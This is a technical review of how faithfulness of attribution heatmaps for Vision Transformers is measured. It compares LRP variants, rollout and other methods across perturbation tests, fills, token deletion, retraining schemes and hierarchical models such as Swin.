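Transformer Attribution's gap of 37.13, AttnLRP's 6.19 and BiCAM's 0.382 come from three different tests, so converting units doesn't make them comparable. For example, multiplying BiCAM's score by 100 would still leave differences in removal unit and range.

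The tests by Chefer and colleagues and by Bakish and colleagues look more alike, since both average accuracy from 10% to 90% removal. For the predicted class, PA-LRP's gap on DeiT-Base is 45.05, about 8 points above Transformer Attribution's 37.13 on ViT-B. For the correct class, the gaps are 40.94 and 39.00, so the lead shrinks to about 2 points, which could come from the two models' different weights. Comparisons within each study are safer, as is the one between Transformer Attribution and its gradient-only successor.

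### BiCAM's scores and its LRP baseline

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with three other methods on each dataset. They call one of them "LRP", but the paper they cite for it introduced Transformer Attribution. Their results therefore don't measure CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

| Dataset | Method | Most-relevant-first (lower is better) | Least-relevant-first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Attention rollout | 0.205 | 0.474 | 0.269 |
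| ImageNet | "LRP" (Transformer Attribution) | 0.174 | 0.514 | 0.340 |
| ImageNet | AGCAM | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.369 |
| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.165 | 0.548 | 0.382 |
| VOC | Attention rollout | 0.714 | 0.862 | 0.148 |
| VOC | "LRP" (Transformer Attribution) | 0.520 | 0.923 | 0.403 |
| VOC | AGCAM | 0.501 | 0.928 | 0.427 |
| VOC | BiCAM | 0.469 | 0.931 | 0.463 |
| COCO | Attention rollout | 0.705 | 0.886 | 0.181 |
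| COCO | "LRP" (Transformer Attribution) | 0.533 | 0.931 | 0.398 |
| COCO | AGCAM | 0.524 | 0.938 | 0.414 |
| COCO | BiCAM | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.441 |

On ImageNet, AGCAM scores best with most-relevant-first removal and BiCAM scores best with least-relevant-first removal. On the other two datasets, BiCAM scores best in both orders. The four methods rank the same by gap on all three datasets, which suggests that this ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of photographs, at least for one ViT.

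The size of the differences depends on the dataset. Transformer Attribution leads rollout by 0.07 on ImageNet, but by 0.25 on VOC and 0.22 on COCO. The larger leads come mostly from the most-relevant-first test. VOC and COCO photographs often contain several objects, and rollout gives the same map for every class, so it probably ranks patches from the wrong object highly. Su and Luo label the VOC and COCO tests "2-class" without explaining the term. If the network chose between only two classes, guessing would be right half the time, which would help explain why even BiCAM's most-relevant-first areas are close to 0.5.

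The test protocol can also change the margin between two methods without changing which one scores better. Two tests compared Transformer Attribution with rollout on ImageNet, using the same type of model. Transformer Attribution led by 4.1 percentage points for the predicted class in the 2021 test and by 0.072 in Su and Luo's test. If Su and Luo's output is accuracy, their margin is 7.2 percentage points, about three quarters larger than in the 2021 test.

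### Do rankings survive a change of settings?

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested this most broadly, but left out ViTs because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks. They compared eight methods, including LRP, on six convolutional networks and four datasets. They did not pair every network with every dataset, and using two removal orders gave 26 test cases in total.

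They measured agreement between rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the four methods with separate curves on ViT-B/16, the correlation between the two removal orders is 0.2. Duan and colleagues called correlations above 0.8 strong and those below 0.6 weak, and they found few strong ones:

| What changed | Comparisons with strong agreement |
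|---|---|
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |

When the most relevant pixels were removed first on ImageNet, LRP was the worst of eight methods on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Rankings were far more stable across training checkpoints of a single network, and for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, they changed very little after epoch 100. Switching to the noisy fill used in the ROAD test didn't make any of the correlations among four test cases strong.

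The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If two methods three places apart swap positions and the other six stay where they are, the correlation drops to 0.79. Some low correlations may come from methods with nearly equal scores changing places. But this can't explain why LRP moved so far between networks, and it doesn't help a reader choose between two similar methods.

Duan and colleagues proposed Meta-Rank, a leaderboard that combines all the rankings according to how often each method beats each of the others. Input × Gradient came first and LRP fifth. But on ViT-B/16, Input × Gradient scored far below every version of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues tested, so a combined ranking may not apply to a model outside the set it came from. It also hides disagreements that may be informative, such as one method finding necessary regions and another finding sufficient ones.

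Rankings were also inconsistent in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) across versions of the test with different removal orders and ways of altering the video, and some versions scored random maps above real ones. The study rates each version by how consistently it ranks methods across videos. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) uses a similar criterion, comparing rankings across 15 combinations of model and dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such results, cites findings by Tomsett and colleagues that the method ranked highest by one faithfulness metric is often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

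Møller and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce heatmaps that score well on insertion and deletion curves. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Ra-NEM's score ranged from 0.261 to 0.466 across three ways of hiding pixels, but the order of the three methods compared stayed the same. The rankings were less stable across models. Ra-NEM came first of nine methods on ResNet50 and also first on ConvNeXt and a ViT, but fifth on VGG16. RISE came first on VGG16 but did poorly on ConvNeXt and the ViT. Ra-NEM has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained to optimize the score used in the test.

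A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a test may be biased towards the same kind of map in every setting. *AttributionLab* (2023) checked for this using networks designed so that the correct attribution was known. When hiding pixels produced inputs unlike the training data, perturbation-test rankings agreed much less with rankings based on the known attribution.

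## Why does the way an image region is hidden matter?

When a test hides part of an image, the network's score can fall for two reasons. The hidden part may have contained evidence for the class, or the altered image may be so unlike the training images that the network can't process it properly. Only the first is relevant to whether the heatmap is faithful.

The second effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

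### The best ranking depends on the fill

Even in a linear model, no fill is neutral. If a test replaces an input $x_i$ that has weight $w_i$ with the fill value $c$, the score drops by

$$w_i(x_i-c).$$

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of two pixels, with values of 0.5 and 0.9 and weights of 2 and 1. With a fill value of 0, hiding the first pixel lowers the score by 1.0 and hiding the second lowers it by 0.9, so the first should rank higher. With a fill value of 0.5, the second should rank higher, because hiding it lowers the score by 0.4, while hiding the first changes nothing because it already has that value.

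In a linear model, replacing input $x_i$ with 0 lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, which is exactly the relevance that the ε-rule assigns to that input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for such a model, a zero fill makes the rankings from Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and some other methods the best possible. By the same argument, a zero fill also favours the ε-rule.

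They also analysed a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The average change in the score then depends only on the weights, and they concluded that plain gradients give the best ranking. The sign seems wrong, because adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. To lower the score fastest, the test should start with the lowest weights. With either sign, the best order differs from the one for a zero fill.

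### What different fills leave behind

The colour of a pixel set to zero depends on whether it is set before or after preprocessing. Preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, so a pixel set to zero beforehand is black, while one set to zero afterwards has roughly the mean colour of the dataset. In the red channel, with the usual ImageNet mean of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229, black becomes −2.12. Some ViTs use 0.5 for both numbers, which makes a zero after preprocessing mid-grey.

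"Mean colour" is ambiguous too. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight colouring strategies and finds that filling each segment with its own mean colour hides less than using one colour for all segments. A ViT image with every patch filled with its own mean colour would still be a 14 × 14 thumbnail of the original.

Blurring leaks information in a similar way. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what completely blurred ImageNet photographs showed. Noise hides the content better but adds texture that wasn't there. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made only of fill, and it confidently predicted some class for most fills.

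Inpainting uses a generative model to replace the hidden region with plausible content. The result looks natural, but the model may put back the evidence the classifier relied on. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap ranks the snow first, the test hides the snow, and the inpainting model paints new snow. The classifier's husky score stays high, so the test penalises a correct heatmap. Two very different rankings can also lead to nearly the same reconstruction and get the same test score.

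Picard and colleagues measured how much information each fill removed and how far it moved the image from the training data, as measured with the network's own features. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. They designed a new fill by optimising an image until the output of the network's second-to-last layer was close to zero. This fill balanced the two effects better, but it requires a separate optimisation for every network.

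Least-relevant-first scores depend more on images unlike the training data than most-relevant-first scores do. With a good heatmap, the most-relevant-first curve drops early, so most of its area comes from images that are still largely intact. The least-relevant-first curve stays high as fill covers more of the image. On ResNet-50, Picard and colleagues found that images far outside the training distribution contributed about 80% of the insertion score, which is equivalent to a least-relevant-first score, but only about 20% of the most-relevant-first deletion score.

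### Leaving tokens out of a Vision Transformer

A test on a ViT can hide patches without filling them in. Attention works with any number of tokens, so the test can delete the hidden patches' tokens after the model has added the position vectors, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. If the test paints over a patch instead, that patch still has a key and a value, and other tokens can attend to it. For example, if a token's attention weights on three patches in the first block are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third patch changes the first two weights to 0.625 and 0.375, while painting over it leaves a third value in the average.

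Jain and colleagues used token deletion to study missingness bias, the tendency of a network to react to the mask instead of the visible part of the image. They removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and deleted the tokens for ViT-S, a small ViT of similar size (22 million parameters).

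ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. With half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. ViT-S often kept its prediction when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

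This comparison changes both the network and the hiding method. An additional experiment separates the two effects by blacking out patches for ViT-S too. ViT-S was still considerably less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the ViT itself, and a perturbation test that paints over patches is less unreliable on a ViT than on this ResNet.

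Jain and colleagues tested heatmaps made with LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own maps did no better than maps from a different network or random maps. On ViT-S with token deletion, the model's own maps clearly did best, and random maps changed few predictions.

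*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which ViTs still classify images correctly after losing tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions. It describes token deletion as free of missingness bias. Jain and colleagues make the same claim in places, but elsewhere say only that deletion substantially reduces the bias. The weaker claim is safer, since a ViT trained on images of 196 patches has normally never seen an image with only 50.

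There is also some evidence that deleting tokens affects a ViT in a similar way to filling the region with natural-looking content. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared token deletion with several fills on a ViT. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, came closest to deletion, both in the probability of the original class and in the ViT's internal features. This is surprising, because deletion doesn't replace the region with anything.

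Token deletion works only for whole patches. A 16 × 16 square that lines up with the patch grid affects one token. If the square is shifted by 8 pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, so painting over it alters four tokens without fully removing any. Jain and colleagues delete every token that a mask touches, which here would remove 1,024 pixels instead of 256. Hiding scattered pixels is the extreme case, since it can alter every token without fully removing any. Token deletion also doesn't carry over directly to Swin, which arranges its tokens in windows and merges them between stages.

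### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR), which works for any architecture. They computed heatmaps for all training and test images, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. The new networks learn that the fill carries no information, so a drop in their accuracy should reflect the evidence lost with the original pixels.

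Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels in tests without retraining. After retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking on three datasets, whether the test removed 10% or 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. The experiment didn't include LRP.

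ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests these new networks, while the heatmaps explain the original one. If the original network recognises a dog by its collar, a faithful map marks the collar. A network retrained with the collar hidden can learn to use the fur instead. Its accuracy may then not fall, which would give the map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay high until every redundant feature is gone.

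ViTs may not need retraining. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much more robust, but ViT-S with token deletion behaved almost the same as before.

### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Retraining also introduces a new source of error, because the shape of the mask can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, and the test covers the object with grey. A retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the grey area, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap gets a bad score.

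*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels a heatmap had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

An alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to see. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together.

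Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods with a single fill colour and with the new fill. The table gives the rank correlations between different versions of the test:

| Rankings compared | Single colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most-relevant-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
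| With and without retraining, least-relevant-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

For example, when the fill was a single colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four versions if the most relevant parts of the image were hidden first, but best if the least relevant parts were hidden first. With the new fill, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining now made little difference, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

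The improvement may not hold in other settings, since the same fill didn't make method rankings agree strongly in Duan and colleagues' tests. ROAD also restores isolated pixels far better than compact regions, because it can only fill the middle of a hidden 16 × 16 patch by spreading colours inwards from the edges. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. Such a bias would disadvantage pixel-level LRP against methods that enlarge a coarse patch grid.

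### Why the perturbation gap helps

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the fill, without changing the network. They first compared ways of hiding regions using the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score, which is the average probability of the original class as random regions are hidden. A high score means the network can still use what remains. The choice of fill had the largest effect on the score, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

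They then ranked several explanation methods, including LRP, in 40 test settings on 100 ImageNet images. The settings combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Three of the methods show how much the fill and the removal order can matter:

| Fill | Removal order | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | Most-relevant-first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradients |
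| Content from a random training image | Least-relevant-first | LRP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | Most-relevant-first | LRP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | Least-relevant-first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradients |

Across the 40 settings, most-relevant-first removal produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and least-relevant-first removal produced 23. The perturbation gap produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied less with the gap, with a standard deviation across the settings of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for LRP's lead over a random order in either test alone.

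The reason is that both curves share the same random baseline. Let $r$ be the area under the curve for a random order, which is the R-OMS score. If a heatmap lowers the most-relevant-first area by $m$ and raises the least-relevant-first area by $l$, then

$$\text{gap}=(r+l)-(r-m)=l+m.$$

A harsher fill lowers $r$, and $r$ limits how far a heatmap can beat the random order in each test. When the output is a probability, $m$ can't exceed $r$ and $l$ can't exceed $1-r$. If a harsh fill gives $r=0.2$, a heatmap can beat the random order by at most 0.2 when the most relevant regions are hidden first, but by up to 0.8 when the least relevant are hidden first. If a gentle fill gives $r=0.7$, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The gap has an upper limit of 1 in both cases because $r$ cancels out.

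However, $l$ and $m$ also depend on the fill, and nothing cancels that dependence. A fill may do more damage in the places one heatmap ranks highly than in those another ranks highly, as in the example with two pixels. Picard and colleagues computed the gap for 12 methods and 10 fills on ResNet-50 and found that the rankings still changed with the fill, about as much as in the one-sided tests. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues missed this because their fills didn't remove enough information. But the fills Blücher and colleagues used included content from other training images, which made the probability of the original class fall steeply, so the results may differ partly because the two studies tested different methods.

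*From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that someone could choose innocent-looking test settings that favour a particular method. It recommends ranking methods across many settings. Varying the fill takes little compute because the heatmaps stay the same.

### Fills and LRP rankings on Vision Transformers

Picard and colleagues repeated their one-sided tests on a ViT with nine fills and 6,000 explanations. Compared with ResNet-50, most-relevant-first rankings were equally unreliable, and insertion rankings depended more on the fill. Deleting tokens may make the images less strange, but tests that fill pixels are sensitive to the fill on ViTs too.

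Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, provide a comparison that includes an LRP-based method. They tested 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images with four fills, recording the probability of the class. The table shows the perturbation gap (insertion area minus deletion area) for four of the methods:

| Model | Method | Mean | Black | Random | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
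| ViT-B | Transformer Attribution | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B | Gradient-only successor | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B | Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B | Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| DeiT-B | Gradient-only successor | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| DeiT-B | Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
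| DeiT-B | Attention rollout | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

On both models, Transformer Attribution clearly beats Integrated Gradients with three of the fills but clearly loses to it with blur. Black and the mean colour give nearly the same results, so for these methods it matters little whether "zero" means black or the mean colour.

The reversal comes from the insertion scores. On ViT-B, Integrated Gradients had a lower, and therefore better, deletion area than Transformer Attribution with all four fills. Its insertion area was worse with the mean colour (0.19 against 0.42) but better with blur (0.69 against 0.61). Integrated Gradients selects pixels scattered all over the image. On a plain background these are probably specks, while on a blurred copy they restore fine detail to a picture whose overall shapes are already visible.

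Blur doesn't always favour Integrated Gradients. The method scored far below AttnLRP in the test of DynamicLRP, which hid whole patches behind a blurred copy. The effect of a fill seems to depend on whether the test hides patches or scattered pixels.

The main comparisons of LRP variants on ViTs each used a single fill. Achtibat and colleagues and Su and Luo both used zero. The effect of the fill on the ranking of CP-LRP and AttnLRP on a ViT therefore has to be inferred from results for LRP on ResNet-50 and for Transformer Attribution on ViTs. Transformer Attribution and its successor make similar maps, and their scores rose and fell together as the fill changed. The scores of CP-LRP and AttnLRP may also move together, but they differ by only 0.13, so even a slight effect could reverse their order. Comparisons between pixel-level LRP maps and coarse patch maps are probably more sensitive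 to the fill, since the reversal with blur was between a pixel map and a patch map. Adding up LRP relevance within each patch and then deleting tokens would remove both the fill and the scattered pixels from such a comparison.

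## Why does the same method score differently on different Vision Transformers?

A method's perturbation gap can differ between two ViTs even if its heatmaps are equally good on both, because logits have no fixed scale. A difference in scale multiplies every method's gap by the same factor, so the ratios between the gaps stay the same. If the ratios change, some methods suit one model better than the other.

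### Scale and ranking on flat models

A flat ViT keeps the same grid of tokens from the first block to the last. Achtibat and colleagues repeated their test on two larger flat models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, which both have 24 blocks instead of the 12 in ViT-B/16. ViT-L/16 has the same patch size as ViT-B/16, while ViT-L/32 cuts the image into only 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
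|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

The gap for CP-LRP with the ε-rule nearly doubles from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16, while rollout's rises by 10% and KernelSHAP's falls by 8%. A difference in logit scale between the two models can't produce this pattern.

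With the ε-rule, CP-LRP is 0.07 behind rollout on ViT-B/16, but 2.10 ahead on ViT-L/16 and 1.38 ahead on ViT-L/32. The 0.07 deficit may not be real, since rollout's published gap on ViT-B/16 doesn't match its separate curves. The comparison with KernelSHAP is clearer, with CP-LRP 2.18 behind on ViT-B/16, 0.61 ahead on ViT-L/16 and 0.83 behind on ViT-L/32.

The γ-rule makes the ranking more stable. With it, AttnLRP comes first and CP-LRP second on all three models, and AttnLRP leads by between 1% and 3%. Achtibat and colleagues repeated their search for the best γ on the larger models and found the same values, but they warn that other models may need different ones.

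The γ-rule helps less on the larger models. It adds 3.53 to CP-LRP's gap on ViT-B/16, 2.01 on ViT-L/16 and 1.92 on ViT-L/32. If noise simply grew with depth, as the gradient-shattering explanation suggests, the two ViT-L models, which have 24 blocks each, should have gained more.

### Seven flat models compared

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on seven flat models, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They hid the most relevant regions first and measured how far accuracy fell, so a higher score is better. The last column shows the gradient-only successor to Transformer Attribution. This method needs a class token, so it has no score on SigLIP-L.

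| Model | Random order | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient-only successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| EVA2-S | 21.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 | 40.7 |
| BEiT2-L | 18.3 | 26.2 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| FlexiViT-L | 19.2 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 53.0 |
| SigLIP-L | 32.8 | 55.4 | 62.2 | – |
| CLIP-H | 28.0 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| DeiT3-H | 29.0 | 56.3 | 40.7 | 64.6 |

AttnLRP scored higher than CP-LRP on five models but lower on FlexiViT-L and, by 15.6 points, on DeiT3-H. CP-LRP's maps also matched object outlines better than AttnLRP's on these two models and worse on the other five. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored higher on all four image collections Mehri and colleagues tried, which suggests that which method scores higher depends more on the model than on the images.

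The random scores show how easily each model loses accuracy when parts of the image disappear. AttnLRP scores higher on ViT-L than on BEiT2-L, but it beats a random order by 12.3 points on ViT-L, compared with 19.4 on BEiT2-L. On FlexiViT-L, its lead is only 2.6 points.

The seven models differ in size, training and internal design, so the comparison doesn't show why the methods rank differently from model to model. One likely factor is that EVA2-S has feed-forward layers that multiply two computed quantities. AttnLRP splits relevance evenly between the two, and this had already improved its scores on LLaMA, which has similar layers.

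The gradient-only successor beats AttnLRP by 10 points on ViT-L, but Achtibat and colleagues found it far behind AttnLRP on ViT-L/16. The two tests used different outputs, and the table above covers only one removal order. The LRP settings may also differ, and the choice between the ε-rule and the γ-rule had a large effect by itself in the earlier test.

Conservation varies between models too. Mehri and colleagues measured the error as the absolute difference between the logit and the sum of the relevances on 100 images. For CP-LRP, this error ranged from 7.8 on FlexiViT-L to 1,233 on EVA2-S, and for AttnLRP from 2.2 on EVA2-S to 38.2 on BEiT2-L. AttnLRP had the smaller error on every model, so the finding in *HiLRP* that CP-LRP retains more of the logit doesn't hold for all models and implementations. But the method with the smaller error didn't always do better in the perturbation test.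 On DeiT3-H, CP-LRP did much better despite an error of 18.1, compared with 5.9 for AttnLRP.

### Windows, merging and linear attention

Many newer ViTs are hierarchical, starting with a fine grid of tokens and making it coarser in stages. *Swin Transformer* (2021) describes one of the best known. Swin starts with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image has 3,136 tokens. Full attention among them would need 9.8 million attention weights per head. Swin computes attention within windows of 7 × 7 tokens, which needs about 154,000. Every second block shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders.

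Between stages, a patch-merging layer joins the vectors of each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring tokens into one vector and passes it through a linear layer. This shrinks the token grid from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7.

Other models save computation differently. PVT reduces the grid of keys and values before each attention step. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simple function $\phi$ of each query and key:

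$$O_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top v_j}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^\top}.$$

The sums over $j$ are the same for every query, so the model computes them once and never needs a full matrix of attention weights.

Attention rollout fails on models like Swin because it multiplies attention matrices of equal size and reads off the class token's row. Swin's matrices cover separate windows, the number of matrices changes between stages, and there is no class token. *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (2023) adapts rollout's gradient-only successor for use on Swin by averaging the rows of tokens that merge. The simplest version of this adaptation put all the relevance in the four corners of the image.

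LRP can handle some of the new steps without any change. Shifting a window only moves numbers, so LRP can return relevance to their original positions. Patch merging is more likely to cause problems, because Swin normalises the joined vector and has no skip connection around this step. If the program uses the ordinary gradient for that normalisation, the total relevance reaching the earlier stages is close to zero.

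The division in linear attention can cause the same loss of relevance. Suppose a numerator of 6 and a denominator of 3 give an output of 2, which has a relevance of 2. Raising the numerator by 1% raises the output by about 1%, so the numerator receives 2. Raising the denominator by 1% lowers the output by about 1%, so the denominator receives −2, and the total is zero. Mehri and colleagues proved that this cancellation is exact whenever the rules for the numerator and the denominator each conserve relevance. Treating the denominator as a constant avoids the cancellation.

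### HiLRP's four types of operation

*HiLRP* proposes that hierarchical models don't need a new rule for every layer, because they arrange the same few operations in different ways. It assigns each operation to one of four types:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value layers, pooling, the linear step in patch merging | γ-rule |
| Product of two computed quantities | Queries × keys, attention weights × values | Treat one factor as constant, as in CP-LRP |
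| Normalisation or gating | Layer normalisation, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | Treat the denominator or gate as constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into heads or windows, shifting, joining vectors | Return relevance to its original position |

If each step conserves relevance, any chain of those steps does too. A program can therefore handle a new model by labelling its layers, provided every layer fits one of the four types.

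In patch merging, the linear layer divides relevance among the four joined tokens. If they contribute 3, 1, 0 and −1 to an output number with a relevance of 1, their shares at γ = 0.25 are 0.94, 0.31, 0 and −0.25. Each share returns to the token it came from. Spatial reduction, the step that shrinks the grid of keys and values, uses the same rule. Its regions can overlap, so a token may receive shares from several outputs, and the method adds these shares.

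As written, HiLRP's γ-rule boosts positive weights instead of positive contributions. This makes no difference if all inputs are positive, but normalised tokens also contain negative numbers. For example, inputs of −2 and −3 with weights of 1 and −1 contribute −2 and 3, so the ε-rule gives them shares of −2 and 3. With γ = 0.25, HiLRP's formula gives −5 and 6, which increases the cancellation that the γ-rule is meant to reduce, while the generalised rule that Achtibat and colleagues used gives −1.14 and 2.14.

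To prevent normalisation layers from silently running without their rule, HiLRP's program replaces every specific normalisation class in the software library and stops if any normalisation layer still runs in its original form.

An experiment in *LibraGrad* shows how much one missing rule can matter. The paper's main method adds up gradient-based relevance from every layer, with corrections for attention, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. On EVA2-S, leaving out only the normalisation correction lowered the perturbation score from 71.7 to 49.9, while the score for matching object outlines fell only from 79.4 to 72.1. Leaving out the attention correction as well raised the perturbation score to 61.2, so the two errors partly offset each other.

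Some models fit none of the four types. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image, so every location depends on all the others. Treating the image-wide mean as a constant made localisation worse and did not improve conservation. Models that process tokens with a recurrence instead of attention would need a fifth rule.

### Maps that locate objects but don't add up

For comparison, *HiLRP* extends AttnLRP directly to hierarchical models, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP has no rule. The table shows how often, in 100 images per model, the most relevant pixel lay on the object (the Pointing Game). "Retained" is the sum of the pixel relevances divided by the logit, and this ratio would be 1 with perfect conservation.

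| Model | Direct extension, Pointing Game | Direct extension, retained | HiLRP, Pointing Game | HiLRP, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On Swin-B, the direct extension triples the total relevance but still locates objects as well as HiLRP does, with a difference of 0.02, or two images. On the other four models, its relevances sum to zero, but the most relevant pixel usually lies on the object. A map can sum to zero and still have a clear maximum, as the values 5, −2 and −3 do. Perturbation tests wouldn't detect the incorrect totals either, because they use only the order of the regions.

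HiLRP localises better on PVT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, but its new normalisation rules may not be the only reason, because it also uses CP-LRP's attention rule instead of AttnLRP's.

HiLRP's totals are far from 1, so its pixel relevances aren't reliable shares of the logit either. *HiLRP* describes conservation as exact for tokens and approximate for pixels, and attributes the difference to the γ-rule in the first convolutional layers. But the γ-rule's shares sum to 1 if a layer has no bias and the stabiliser is negligible, so biases probably absorb much of the missing relevance.

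Total relevance can also depend on γ. On Swin and PVT-v2, conservation held at every γ setting, but on EfficientViT-B2 relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero. A total close to the logit doesn't prove that the map is good, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

*HiLRP* also compares Pointing Game scores across eight ViTs, including two flat ones, and claims that its method has the highest average and the smallest spread. The results table confirms the highest average but not the smallest spread, since HiLRP's scores range from 0.70 on ViT-B to 0.98 on PVT-v2, while LIME's range only from 0.80 to 0.90. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin and MaxViT but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is lower than a randomly placed point would score. The fixed central blob that beat most methods on average precision also scores very well in this test.

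### Agreement with Shapley values
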